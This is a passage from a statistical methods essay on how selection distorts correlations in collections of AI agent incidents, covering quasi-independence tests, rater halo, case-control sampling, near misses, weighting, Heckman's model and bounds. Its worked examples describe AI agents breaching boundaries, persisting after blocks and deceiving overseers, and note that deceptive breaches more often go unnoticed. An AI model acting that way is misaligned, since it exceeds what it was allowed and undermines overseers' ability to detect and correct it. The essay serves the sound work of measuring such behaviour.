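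That doesn't show that deception and harm are independent among the 400 reports. Traits can be quasi-independent in the allowed cells but strongly related once the forbidden cells are filled in. The tests can also miss a real link within the allowed region. Tenzer and colleagues simulated samples of 100 in which the first variable had to be smaller than the second. Their weighted shuffle test detected dependence in 74% of samples when the true correlation was −0.5, but in only 19% when it was +0.5.

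A two-by-two table with one forbidden cell has 1 × 1 − 1 = 0 degrees of freedom, so it can't be used to test independence. Junker (2007), in the lecture notes *36-720*, illustrates this with animals that researchers try to catch twice. They catch 11 both times, 34 only the first time and 43 only the second, and never see the animals that escape both times. Independence requires that 11 × (number never caught) = 34 × 43, which means about 133 animals were never caught. The observed counts can't contradict independence, because any three counts are compatible with it for some value of the fourth. Junker concludes that one can assume independence to estimate the missing cell, but can't test it.

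METR's table of overreach against deception has this form if every incident has at least one of the two traits. Suppose 25 incidents had both, 10 had only overreach and 9 had only deception. If the traits were independent, we would expect 10 × 9 / 25 = 3.6 runs with neither. METR's tests certainly included more clean runs than that, but METR didn't list every run with one trait either, so this comparison can't show whether the traits are independent.

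### Moving the cut-off and scoring rejected cases

Step 5 is to change the cut-off and check whether the correlation changes too. Raising the required total from 2 to 3 leaves 11 of the 40 incidents, and the correlation goes from −0.68 to −0.38. Those 11 form a two-by-two table in which one cell must be empty, so the row and column totals alone determine the −0.38. Some change is normal even for a real relationship, because a stricter cut-off narrows the range. The analyst should therefore compare each correlation with the null value for the same cut-off.

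The same exercise works for sources. In the Kumar and colleagues registry, 336 records involve a generative AI system that acted, and 24% of these describe real harm. The website that supplied the most records contributed 75, none of which involved real harm. Dropping that website raises the share to 31%, and dropping the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. A single prolific researcher can shift a percentage or a correlation as much as a change in the rule can.

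With only the list, the analyst can test a stricter cut-off but not a looser one. Testing a looser one requires step 6, scoring a random sample of the rejected cases. Before scoring any, the analyst can compare the number of rejected cases with the number that independence predicts. Given the 60%, 20% and 20% shares from step 4, independence implies that 60 of every 100 reports fail the criterion, so a list of 40 should come with about 60 rejected reports. This prediction is rough because it depends on small counts, but the team rejected 360 reports, six times as many as predicted.

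Suppose the analyst then scores 60 of the 360.

| Rejected reports | Expected if independent | Found |
|---|---|---|
| No deception, no harm | 36 | 54 |
| Mild deception only | 12 | 3 |
| Mild harm only | 12 | 3 |

Far more of the rejected reports are clean than independence predicts. Each sampled report represents six reports, so counting it six times gives an estimate for all 400.

| Reports included | Number | Correlation of deception and harm |
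|---|---|---|
| Total of 3 or more | 11 | −0.38 |
| Total of 2 or more (the list) | 40 | −0.68 |
| Total of 1 or more | 76 | −0.42 |
| All filed reports | 400 | +0.27 |

Deception and harm go together among the filed reports, although the list showed a strong negative correlation and passed the quasi-independence test.

The rejected reports can't be used to correct for selection on breach, because all 400 forms began with a breach. They also leave out the forms that engineers closed without filing, which probably involved little harm. To correct for these earlier stages of selection, the analyst would have to sample those closed forms and ordinary runs that never opened a form. Real collections can also have many rejected cases. Shaffer Shane and colleagues had about 182,500 reports that passed their first screening but scored below 5.

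### Other collections and unrelated traits

In step 7, the analyst looks for the same correlation in collections with different criteria. If another firm lists every incident in which an agent destroyed data, whether or not the agent was deceptive, its list can't have the trade-off between deception and harm that the first team's rule created. A link between persistence and deception that appears in both lists is less likely to be a product of either rule.

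Agreement between collections is weaker evidence if they share an earlier filter. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* combines three repositories with different rules, but all three rely mainly on English-language news, legal and regulatory reports. A pattern that journalists create could appear in all of them.

If a collection has several routes of entry, the comparison can be made within it. Kumar and colleagues report real harm in 8% of records about AI assistants, 8% for systems that ask for approval, 24% for semi-autonomous systems and 54% for fully autonomous ones. They don't conclude from this that autonomy is dangerous, because the groups' records entered by different routes. Harmful events usually surface as attacks in the wild or failures without an attacker, and the fully autonomous group has 33 such records while the approval group has only two. Comparing autonomy levels within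 one route would be fairer, although the approval group's two records are too few for this.

Step 8 is to test a pair of traits that can't be related in the source population. Suppose the firm's software randomly assigns each run to one of two data centres. The choice of centre can't make an agent lie. If 15 of the 20 seriously deceptive incidents came from the first centre, compared with 7 of the other 20, phi would be +0.40. The most likely explanation would be that deceptive runs at the second centre are missing from the list, perhaps because that centre deletes its logs sooner. A phi near zero would be less informative, because it would be evidence only against filters that treat the two centres differently.

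### How large a correlation has to be

A small collection is not enough to tell a weak correlation from chance. With 44 cases, the size of METR's list, a correlation below about 0.30 is not significant at the 5% level.

| Cases | Smallest correlation significant at 5% |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.44 |
| 44 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.20 |
| 400 | 0.10 |

These limits hold only if the cases are independent and the null value is zero. If step 4 gives a different null value, the analyst has to measure the correlation's distance from that value and judge it against the spread of the simulated results. A true correlation of 0.30 would reach significance in only about half of all samples of 44. The true correlation would have to be about 0.41 to reach significance in 80% of them.

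Testing several pairs makes false alarms more likely. With breach left out, the invented list has three pairs of scores. If the tests were independent and none of the traits were related, the chance of at least one significant result would be 14%. *A Simple Simultaneous Test Procedure for Quasi‐Independence in Contingency Tables* (Goodman, 1971) gives a way to limit such errors in a series of quasi-independence tests on one table, even if the researcher chose the hypotheses after looking at the data.

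### Telling selection from rater halo

A correlation can also come from the people or models doing the scoring. Rater halo occurs when one strong impression of a case affects every score the rater gives it. A rater who is shocked by an agent's lie may also judge the agent more persistent and more harmful. If a general impression accounts for a fifth of the variance in each of two otherwise unrelated scores, they will correlate at +0.20.

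Halo usually makes correlations between traits more positive, whereas including only incidents whose total score passes a cut-off makes them more negative, so the two effects can cancel out. The analyst can separate them by changing the raters and the selection one at a time. Rescoring the same 40 incidents with a different rater for each trait should reduce halo without changing the selection. To change the selection but keep the halo, the analyst can add rejected cases scored by the same rater.

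Suppose persistence and deception correlate at +0.35 in the invented list when one person scores both, but at +0.12 when two people score one trait each from only the relevant part of the log. The obvious explanation would be a halo effect, but the excerpts might also have left out context and made the scores less reliable. Having two people score each trait would show how well they agree, provided the second person can't see the first one's scores. Kumar and colleagues don't report a measure of agreement for the registry they describe because the second reviewer could see the existing labels.

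Language models may also let one impression of an incident affect several scores. Shaffer Shane and colleagues used one prompt to score each post for scheming, for harm and for "unknown unknowns", so a vivid post could get higher scores on all three. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, took more care with the AI Incident Database by using two requests. In the first, the model summarised the incident and identified the harms. In the second, it rated their severity from structured facts alone, because commentary in the original reports had led to errors. It still rated all ten categories of harm together, so one impression could affect several ratings. Spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's.

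### What a collection should publish

An outside analyst can do these checks only if the collector has kept and published the necessary information. For the invented list, that information would fit on one page.

| Item | What the firm would publish |
|---|---|
| Criterion | Breach = 1 and deception + harm ≥ 2, with the date of any change |
| Route | Automatic alert, then an engineer's decision to file, with the number of forms closed unfiled |
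| Counts | 400 forms filed, 40 listed, 360 rejected for a total below 2 |
| Rejected sample | Scores for 60 rejected forms drawn at random |
| Scoring | The guide, who scored each trait, and what else they could see |

Kumar and colleagues publish more of this information than most. They state what their registry excludes, name the 17 types of source they searched, and preserve their decisions to merge 115 duplicates among 602 candidates. They also keep a separate file of 52 leads that lack adequate evidence. But the registry has 487 records, which is exactly 602 minus 115, so the candidate count must leave out any events that the scope rule had already excluded, which are the ones an analyst would most want to sample.

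Some firms can't release rejected transcripts because they contain customers' data or details of security flaws. These firms can still release the number of rejected cases and the reason for each rejection. In the invented example, the figure of 360 was enough to cast serious doubt on independence before anyone had scored a rejected report.

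## Correcting for selection

Any correction for selection needs something the collection lacks, either new data or an assumption. The methods in this section are ordered roughly by how much new data they need, starting with the most. Case-control sampling needs scores for extra runs, while the simplest bounds need no data beyond the collection. Most methods in between need both traits to vary among the recorded incidents, so they fail when every entry is a breach.

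### Adding comparison cases

In the earlier example of a company with 1,000 runs, agents deceived in 30 of the 100 runs with a breach and in 45 of the 900 without one. The company has scored only the runs with a breach for deception. Scoring the other 900 would complete the table, but a random sample of 100 of them would include about 5 deceptive runs and so give about the same odds ratio.

| | Deceptive | Honest | Odds of deception |
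|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 breaches | 30 | 70 | 0.429 |
| All 900 other runs | 45 | 855 | 0.0526 |
| Random 100 of the other runs | 5 | 95 | 0.0526 |

Sampling one run in nine divides both 45 and 855 by nine, and the nines cancel:

odds ratio = (30 × 855/9) / (70 × 45/9) = (30 × 855) / (70 × 45) = 8.14

Epidemiologists call this a case-control study. It also recovers the two rates of deception, 30% with a breach and 5% without. It doesn't recover the chance of a breach, because the analyst has fixed the number of breaches in the sample. In the combined sample, 30 of the 35 deceptive runs involve a breach (86%), compared with 30 of 75 in the population (40%). *The role of the geometric mean in case-control studies* (2022) states more generally that an analyst who samples by outcome can recover the odds ratio, but not the difference or ratio between risks of the outcome.

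The phi coefficient changes too, from +0.28 in the population to +0.33 in the sample. According to *Case-control studies for rare diseases* (2012), only measures built from the odds ratio stay the same when the sampling changes the row or column totals. If the company knows it drew one run in nine, it can count each sampled run nine times and get the population phi as well.

The savings can be large when the outcome is rare. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) discusses 303,814 yearly records of pairs of countries, of which only 1,042 are of countries at war. It recommends collecting data on every war and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs, which can save up to 99% of the variable cost of data collection. An analyst learns more about the causes of war from a record of a war than from one more record of peace between two countries that barely deal with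 each other.

A small sample still makes the estimate less precise. With 100 comparison runs, the 95% confidence interval around 8.14 is about 3.0 to 22. With 500 it is 4.5 to 15, and with all 900 it is 4.8 to 14, so most of the gain in precision comes from the first few hundred runs.

The same approach works for several traits at once. Logistic regression predicts the log odds of a breach from a set of traits. If the regression has the right form, case-control sampling shifts only its intercept, here by the logarithm of 9, or 2.20. Leaving out an important interaction between traits may make the coefficients depend on the sampling.

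### How comparison cases go wrong

King and Zeng require each group to be either complete or a random sample. Adding comparison runs corrects for the absence of runs without a breach, but not for a biased choice of breaches. If the company published all 30 deceptive breaches but only half of the 70 honest ones, the odds ratio would be (30 × 95) / (35 × 5), or 16.3, however well it chose the comparison runs.

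The comparison runs must also come from the same source population as the breaches. King and Zeng's example compares liver cancer patients at a local hospital with a random sample of Americans without the disease. The patients had sought care, found a specialist and taken the right tests, so the groups differ in more than cancer. One remedy is to choose the comparison group from people who took the same test and were healthy. The results then apply only to people who would take such a test.

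Suppose all 100 breaches happened on hard tasks. Of the 900 other runs, 300 were on hard tasks and 30 of those were deceptive, while 600 were on easy tasks and 15 of those were deceptive.

| Source of comparison runs | Share deceptive | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All other runs | 5% | 8.1 |
| Easy tasks only | 2.5% | 16.7 |
| Hard tasks only | 10% | 3.9 |

An analyst who took comparison runs from whichever logs were easiest to get might end up with only easy tasks, which would double the odds ratio. The odds ratio of 3.9 measures only how strongly breaches and deception go together among agents on hard tasks, so it is the better figure for separating deception from difficulty. Reading the comparison runs less carefully also inflates the odds ratio. A reviewer who found only half of the lies in a random sample of all other runs would also report 16.7.

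Unnoticed breaches are harder to deal with, because they are counted among the comparison runs. Suppose 50 of the 900 runs without a recorded breach did include one, and 25 of those were deceptive. Counting them as breaches gives 55 deceptive and 95 honest runs with a breach, against 20 deceptive and 830 honest runs without one. The true odds ratio is then 24, and the study's estimate is only a third of that. If none of the 50 had been deceptive, the true ratio would be 4.5 and the study would have overstated it. Understatement seems more likely, since agents that lie well are harder to catch. The remedy is to check the sampled comparison runs for breaches as well as for deception.

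Some studies deliberately draw the comparison group from all runs, including those with a breach. About 7.5% of such a sample would be deceptive, and the calculation would give (30/70) / (7.5/92.5), or 5.3. This is the ratio of the breach rate in deceptive runs (40%) to the rate in honest runs (7.6%), not the odds ratio. An analyst can use either design but has to know which one produced the number.

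Outsiders usually can't do any of this for a public collection, because the ordinary runs are in company logs. For a collection that draws on many companies, it may not even be clear which runs make up the source population.

### Near misses

A company that won't release ordinary runs may still have records of near misses, in which an agent tried to cross a boundary and something stopped it. These near misses resemble the people who took the cancer test and were healthy. Near misses come from the same monitoring system as the breaches and often from the same kinds of task, and somebody has already looked at them.

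Suppose 50 of the company's 900 runs without a breach were near misses, and agents deceived in 12 of those.

| | Runs | Deceptive | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Near miss | 50 | 12 | 24% |
| No attempt | 850 | 33 | 3.9% |

Comparing breaches only with near misses gives an odds ratio of 1.4. Both groups consist of agents that tried to overstep, so this ratio measures whether deceptive agents were more likely to succeed once they tried. It doesn't show that breaches and deception have little to do with each other. Comparing all 150 attempts with the 850 other runs gives an odds ratio of 9.6, so in this example deception is associated much more strongly with trying to overstep than with succeeding.

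Near misses are therefore the right comparison for a security team that wants to know which attempts succeed. An analyst who wants to know how agents that overstep differ from those that don't also needs runs in which the agent made no attempt.

Near misses are also subject to selection. A blocked attempt leaves a record only where a control existed to block it, so recorded near misses come mostly from well-defended systems. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, recommend logging failures that someone catches before they take effect. They note that aviation has a mature confidential reporting system, while medical AI and content moderation have nothing as standardised. Under METR's criterion, though, a blocked attempt to open a forbidden file could itself be an incident, in which case it couldn't also serve as a comparison case.

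### Weighting by the chance of entry

If every kind of run had some chance of entering the collection, the analyst can correct the table without scoring anything new, by counting each recorded case as one divided by its chance of entry. A case with a one-in-five chance then counts as five. Suppose a collection holds 87 of the same 1,000 runs.

| Kind of run | In the collection | Chance of entry | Weight | Estimated number |
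|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach and deception | 24 | 80% | 1.25 | 30 |
| Breach only | 35 | 50% | 2 | 70 |
| Deception only | 9 | 20% | 5 | 45 |
| Neither | 19 | 1 in 45 | 45 | 855 |

The unweighted odds ratio is (24 × 19) / (35 × 9), or 1.4. The weighted one is 8.14.

The corrected result is only as accurate as the chances of entry used to calculate it. In the last section's example, the analyst drew one rejected report in six and so knew the weight exactly. Nobody knows the chances for a collection that depends on the press or on user posts, and errors matter most for the runs least likely to enter. If runs with neither trait really had a 1 in 90 chance of entry, the 19 in the collection would stand for 1,710 and the odds ratio would be 16.3.

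An error that scales all four chances by the same factor doesn't change the odds ratio or phi. If each chance were half what the analyst thought, every estimated count would double, but both measures would stay the same. Mengesha and colleagues similarly argue that a comparison between two years is more reliable than a total for either, because a bias that stays the same cancels out.

Weighting fails if any kind of run had no chance of entering the collection. In a collection of breaches, the two rows without a breach have zero chance of entry, so their weight would be 1/0, and there are no cases to apply it to. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) and *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) face this problem when they use data gathered under one decision rule to estimate how another would have performed. For cases that the first rule could never produce,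 both papers fill in the lowest possible outcome and then the highest, and report the range between the two resulting estimates.

### Modelling the selection

When the chances of entry are unknown, an analyst can try to estimate them from facts that exist for every run. The economist James Heckman published the best-known method in 1979. With X for a run's overreach score and Y for its deception score, it uses two equations:

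Y = β0 + β1X + ε

S = γ0 + γ1X + γ2Z + v

A run enters the collection, and so gets a deception score, only if S is above zero. Z is something that affects entry but not deception, such as whether the company picked the run at random for an audit. The term ε stands for everything else that affects deception, and v for everything else that affects entry. The model assumes that ε and v follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ and standard deviations of σ and 1, respectively.

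If ρ is positive, the hidden causes of deception also make entry more likely. Average deception among the recorded runs is then

β0 + β1X + ρσλ

where λ is large for runs that were unlikely to enter. It equals the height of the normal curve at the run's predicted S, divided by the run's chance of entry. A run with a 5% chance has a λ of 2.06, and one with a 50% chance has a λ of 0.80.

Suppose the true slope is 0.6, σ is 0.8 and ρ is 0.5. Runs with low overreach have a 5% chance of entry, and runs that score two points higher have a 50% chance. True average deception rises by 1.2 between the two groups. Selection adds ρσλ to the recorded average, which is 0.4 × 2.06, or 0.83, in the first group and 0.32 in the second. The recorded average therefore rises by 0.69, which gives a slope of 0.35. Heckman's method estimates each run's chance of entry from X and Z, calculates λ, and adds it to the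 regression as an extra variable. This returns the slope to 0.6.

This requires X and Z for all runs, including those that never entered the collection, but deception scores only for the recorded ones. A company could extract both X and Z from its logs automatically if it used a simple measure of overreach, such as the number of blocked requests.

The method depends heavily on Z. Without it, λ is calculated from X alone, and its effect is hard to separate from that of X because λ is almost a straight line over much of its range. As predicted S goes from −2 to 0, λ falls from 2.37 to 0.80. At −1 it is 1.53, while a straight line between those two values would give 1.59. The estimate would depend on that small difference, and a slight departure from the normal distribution could produce one just as large. A good Z is hard to find for AI incidents. A company's fame affects press coverage, for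 example, but famous companies may also run different models on different tasks.

If X is "breach" and every scored run has X = 1, the analyst can't use the model to estimate β1, the quantity they wanted. Average deception is then β0 + β1 plus the selection term, so they can estimate the sum of β0 and β1 but not either one separately.

### Corrections from one known number

The range-restriction correction needs only the spread of overreach among all runs. It reverses the earlier formula, with u as the collection's standard deviation divided by that of all runs:

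r = (r′/u) / √(1 − r′² + r′²/u²)

For a correlation of 0.29 in the collection and a u of 0.4, the numerator is 0.725 and the denominator is 1.20, which gives the original correlation of 0.60. To find u, the company would have to score a random sample of ordinary runs for overreach, but it wouldn't have to check them for deception.

The correction magnifies errors along with the correlation. If the collection held 44 incidents, the 95% confidence interval around 0.29 would be about −0.01 to +0.54, and the correction would widen it to −0.02 to +0.85. Errors in u also affect the corrected figure, which would be 0.71 with a u of 0.3 and 0.52 with a u of 0.5.

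The formula can also make the estimate worse if selection depended on both traits. In the earlier example of a panel that keeps the top 5% on the sum of two unrelated scores, the correlation in the collection is −0.76 and u is 0.75. The formula changes the correlation to −0.84, which is further from the true value of zero.

If the spread is zero, r′ is 0/0, and the formula then divides it by zero. The formula is also unreliable when the spread is tiny. If u were 0.02, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as an r′ of about 0.015, far too small to detect in 44 incidents. Chance alone could produce an r′ of +0.3 or −0.3, which the formula would convert to +0.998 or −0.998.

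Truncated regression uses a different number, the cut-off. It applies when a collection admits every run with a deception score above some value c and the analyst has no data at all on the rest. The method chooses the β0, β1 and σ that make the recorded scores most probable, given that only scores above c could appear. Each run contributes

(probability density of Y given X) / (probability that Y exceeds c given X)

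With a slope of 0.6, a σ of 0.8 and a cut-off of 1.645, only the most deceptive 5% of runs are recorded. At an overreach of 0, average deception is 0 across all runs but 1.94 among recorded runs. At an overreach of 2, the averages are 1.2 and 2.15. The recorded average therefore rises by only 0.21, while the true average rises by 1.2. Truncated regression can recover the true slope from the recorded runs because, if the scatter is normally distributed, only one combination of slope and scatter would produce this pattern above this cut-off.

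The method's conclusions about the missing runs therefore depend entirely on the assumed shape of the distribution. Deception scores are unlikely to have that shape, since most ordinary runs would score exactly zero. The method also requires the collection to include every run above the cut-off, whereas real collections miss many. It needs overreach to vary among the recorded runs, so it can't compare runs that had breaches with runs that had none.

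### Using only the reports

Capture-recapture, the method from the animal-catching example in the last section, uses the overlap between two ways of recording cases to estimate how many went unrecorded. The earlier collection that included runs with either trait had 10 runs with both, 90 with only a breach and 90 with only deception, so the estimate for runs with neither is 90 × 90 / 10, or 810.

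This is correct only because the traits in that example were independent. The method assumes independence, so it can't test for it. In the other example, which had 50 runs in each of the three visible cells, the method would estimate 50 runs in the fourth instead of 850, hiding a phi of +0.44.

A reader who knew the total number of runs could fill the cell without that assumption, provided the collection included every run with either trait. Subtracting the 190 collected runs from a total of 1,000 leaves 810 in the cell and an odds ratio of 1, while a total of 10,000 leaves 9,810 and an odds ratio of 12. A company could therefore settle the question for its own collection by publishing just this total.

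Capture-recapture is more useful for estimating how many breaches went unnoticed. Suppose a company had 100 honest and 100 deceptive breaches, and its monitoring software and its users each independently detected 60% of the honest ones and 20% of the deceptive ones.

| Breaches | Noticed by both | By software only | By users only | Estimated unnoticed | Truly unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
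| Honest | 36 | 24 | 24 | 16 | 16 |
| Deceptive | 4 | 16 | 16 | 64 | 64 |
| Combined | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 80 |

Of the 120 breaches that somebody noticed, 36 (30%) involved deception. Estimating the numbers of deceptive and other breaches separately gives the true share, 50%. A single estimate for all breaches misses half of the unnoticed ones, because a breach that the software misses is more likely to be deceptive, and so users are more likely to miss it too. Any other trait that makes a breach hard to notice by both routes would cause a similar error, even within the two groups. A third independent route would let the analyst test for some of this dependence, but adding routes for finding breaches would not provide data on runs without one.

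Drug safety regulators have a related problem, because they receive reports of suspected side effects but often don't know how many people took each drug without trouble. They can use disproportionality analysis to check whether a side effect makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. The usual measure is the reporting odds ratio.

For agents, a reporting odds ratio might compare 100 incidents involving one product, 30 of them deceptive, with 400 involving other products, 40 of them deceptive. The ratio is (30/70) / (40/360), or 3.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.3 to 6.6. A regulator would treat that as a reason to look more closely at the product.

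The figure compares reports rather than runs, so it equals the ratio of deception rates per run only if the products have other kinds of incident equally often and people report all of them in the same proportions. If the developer fixed a bug and halved the product's 70 honest failures, the reporting odds ratio would rise to 7.7, even though the agent would deceive as often as before. A news story about the product's deception could also raise the ratio by prompting users to report more of it.

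The reporting odds ratio can't measure the link between breach and deception in a list of breaches, because the list has no incidents without a breach for comparison. The ratio can still be used to compare products, tasks or any other trait that varies among the entries.

### Bounds

An analyst who has no extra data and doesn't trust the assumptions can still calculate the range of answers the data allow. If 30% of breaches involve deception and nothing is known about other runs, the rate among those runs could be anything from 0% to 100%. The rate among breaches minus the rate among other runs therefore lies between −70 and +30 percentage points.

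The economist Charles Manski developed this approach from 1989 onwards. His *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains that the width of such a range for a single rate equals the share of cases that are missing. Of the company's 1,000 runs, 900 have no score. The overall rate of deception would be 3% if none of those were deceptive and 93% if all of them were, so the range is 90 percentage points wide. Collecting ten times as many breaches from ten times as many runs would not narrow it, because, as *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) points out, only a different and better kind of data reduces an identification problem.

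Critics find such ranges too wide to be useful. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that worst-case bounds on a treatment's effect often include zero, and that the statistician William Cochran considered a similar idea for surveys but abandoned it as too conservative. The objection is even stronger for a collection of breaches, because the range for the difference includes zero whatever share of the breaches involves deception.

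Manski replies that a wide range is an honest result, and that a precise one would rest on assumptions few people believe. Stronger assumptions give stronger but less credible conclusions, a trade-off he calls the law of decreasing credibility. An analyst can add assumptions one at a time and show how much each narrows the range. Assuming that agents deceive no more often in ordinary runs than in breaches narrows it to between 0 and +30 points, but this assumes the direction of the link that the analyst wanted to find.

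Partial data can be more useful than such an assumption. Suppose three companies have each reviewed some of their ordinary runs but can't say how they chose which runs to review.

| Company | Share of ordinary runs reviewed | Deceptive among those reviewed | Possible rate in all ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 5% | 4% to 24% |
| B | 50% | 20% | 10% to 60% |
| C | 90% | 2% | 1.8% to 11.8% |

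If the true rate is the same at all three companies, it must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 10% and 11.8%. The rate among breaches is 30%, so the difference would be 18 to 20 percentage points. This narrow range depends on the assumption that the companies have the same rate. The data could have contradicted that assumption. If company C's range had ended at 9%, no single rate would have fitted all three.

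Mengesha and colleagues use a simpler bound, treating the recorded harm as a minimum for the true total. The bound holds as long as the recorded cases are genuine and include no duplicates.

### How strong would selection have to be?

When a collection contains both groups, the analyst can calculate how much selection it would take to produce the observed link. *Bounding Bias Due to Selection* (Smith and VanderWeele, 2019) gives a formula for this. Suppose that among listed breaches, agents that kept trying after a block deceived 45% of the time and the others 15%, a risk ratio of 3. Some hidden factor, such as the difficulty of the task, may affect both deception and which breaches get listed.

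The formula uses two numbers for each group. The first, e, is the most by which the hidden factor can multiply the chance of deception. The second, s, is how unevenly the factor is spread between listed and unlisted breaches. Selection can inflate the risk ratio by at most the product, over the two groups, of

e × s / (e + s − 1)

If all four numbers are 2, each group contributes 4/3, and the product is 1.78. The true risk ratio is then at least 3 / 1.78, or 1.7. For selection to explain the whole link, all four numbers would have to reach 2.9, or some would have to be higher still to make up for lower ones. In general, for an observed risk ratio RR, this threshold is

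√RR + √(RR − √RR)

Smith and VanderWeele apply their bound on selection bias to a Brazilian study of the Zika virus and microcephaly, a birth defect. The study found an odds ratio of 73.1 but left out pregnancies that ended in miscarriage or abortion. For selection bias alone to explain the result, the four risk ratios in the bound would each have to be 16.6, which they consider implausible.

If deception itself affects listing, the hidden factor is listing, and the threshold falls to √RR, or 1.73 for a risk ratio of 3. Among the persistent agents, listed breaches would have to be 1.73 times as likely to involve deception as unlisted ones, and among the other agents the reverse would have to hold by the same factor. If listing favoured deception in both groups, the ratio among the persistent agents would have to reach 3 on its own. Since a lie can both hide a breach and make it more newsworthy,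 analysts of AI incidents should probably check these thresholds as well.

None of this helps with a trait that every entry shares, because there is no observed risk ratio to start from. The numbers used to calculate the bounds also come from judgement. *SelectionBias* (2023), which describes free software for calculating these and other bounds, warns that those numbers can be hard to specify, especially when many things affect selection. *Multiple-bias sensitivity analysis using bounds* (2020) extends the approach to selection, confounding and misclassification together. That would suit incident data, where some breaches go unlisted and scorers miss some of the lies in those that are listed.

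Srivastava and Sah propose using Manski's bounds and a related measure, the E-value, to study whether more automated systems do more harm in AI incident databases. They don't try either one on data. The registry that Kumar and colleagues described allows a rough trial. Real harm occurred in 54% of its records about fully autonomous systems and 8% of those about systems that ask for approval.

The difference is 46 points. If a share m of each kind of incident were missing, the difference among all incidents could be as low as 46 × (1 − m) − 100 × m. With 10% missing, the range is 31 to 51 points. With about 32% missing, the range includes zero. AI incident collections very probably miss more than that.

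The E-value, RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)), is about 13 for these figures, which is more reassuring but perhaps misleading. Srivastava and Sah define it for a confounder, a hidden cause of both automation and harm. But selection can distort both groups at once, and Smith and VanderWeele's general threshold for the same risk ratio is only 4.6.

Another characteristic in the registry has a much stronger link to harm than that. Real harm was about 50 times as common among attacks and failures in the wild as among disclosed flaws and research demonstrations. If that gap held at both levels of automation, selection could explain the whole ratio once incidents in the wild were over-represented by a factor of 2.7 among the recorded fully autonomous cases and under-represented by the same factor among the others.

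| Method | Extra data needed | Key assumption | When every entry is a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-control sampling | Scores for a random sample of runs without a breach | Listed breaches are representative, and the comparison runs come from the same source and contain no unnoticed breaches | Works, because the new runs restore the variance |
| Near misses as comparison cases | Records of blocked attempts | The question is about which attempts succeed | Works for that question only |
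| Weighting | The chance of entry for each kind of run | The chances are correct and above zero | Fails, with a weight of 1/0 |
| Heckman's model | Overreach and a factor such as random audits, for all runs | Normal errors, and the factor doesn't affect deception | Fails, because β0 and β1 can't be separated |
| Range-restriction correction | The spread of one score in all runs | Straight line, even scatter, selection on that score alone | Fails, with 0/0 |
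| Truncated regression | The exact cut-off | Normal errors, and every run above the cut-off enters | Fails, because overreach must vary |
| Capture-recapture | A second way of recording the same events | The two ways are independent | Estimates unnoticed breaches, but not runs without one |
| Reporting odds ratio | Reports about other products | Other incidents occur and get reported equally often | Fails for breach, works for traits that vary |
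| Manski's bounds | None | The missing values have a known minimum and maximum | Works, but the range for the difference includes zero |
| Smith and VanderWeele's bounds | Judgements about the strength of hidden factors | Those factors account for the selection, and there is no other bias | Fails, because there is no risk ratio to correct |
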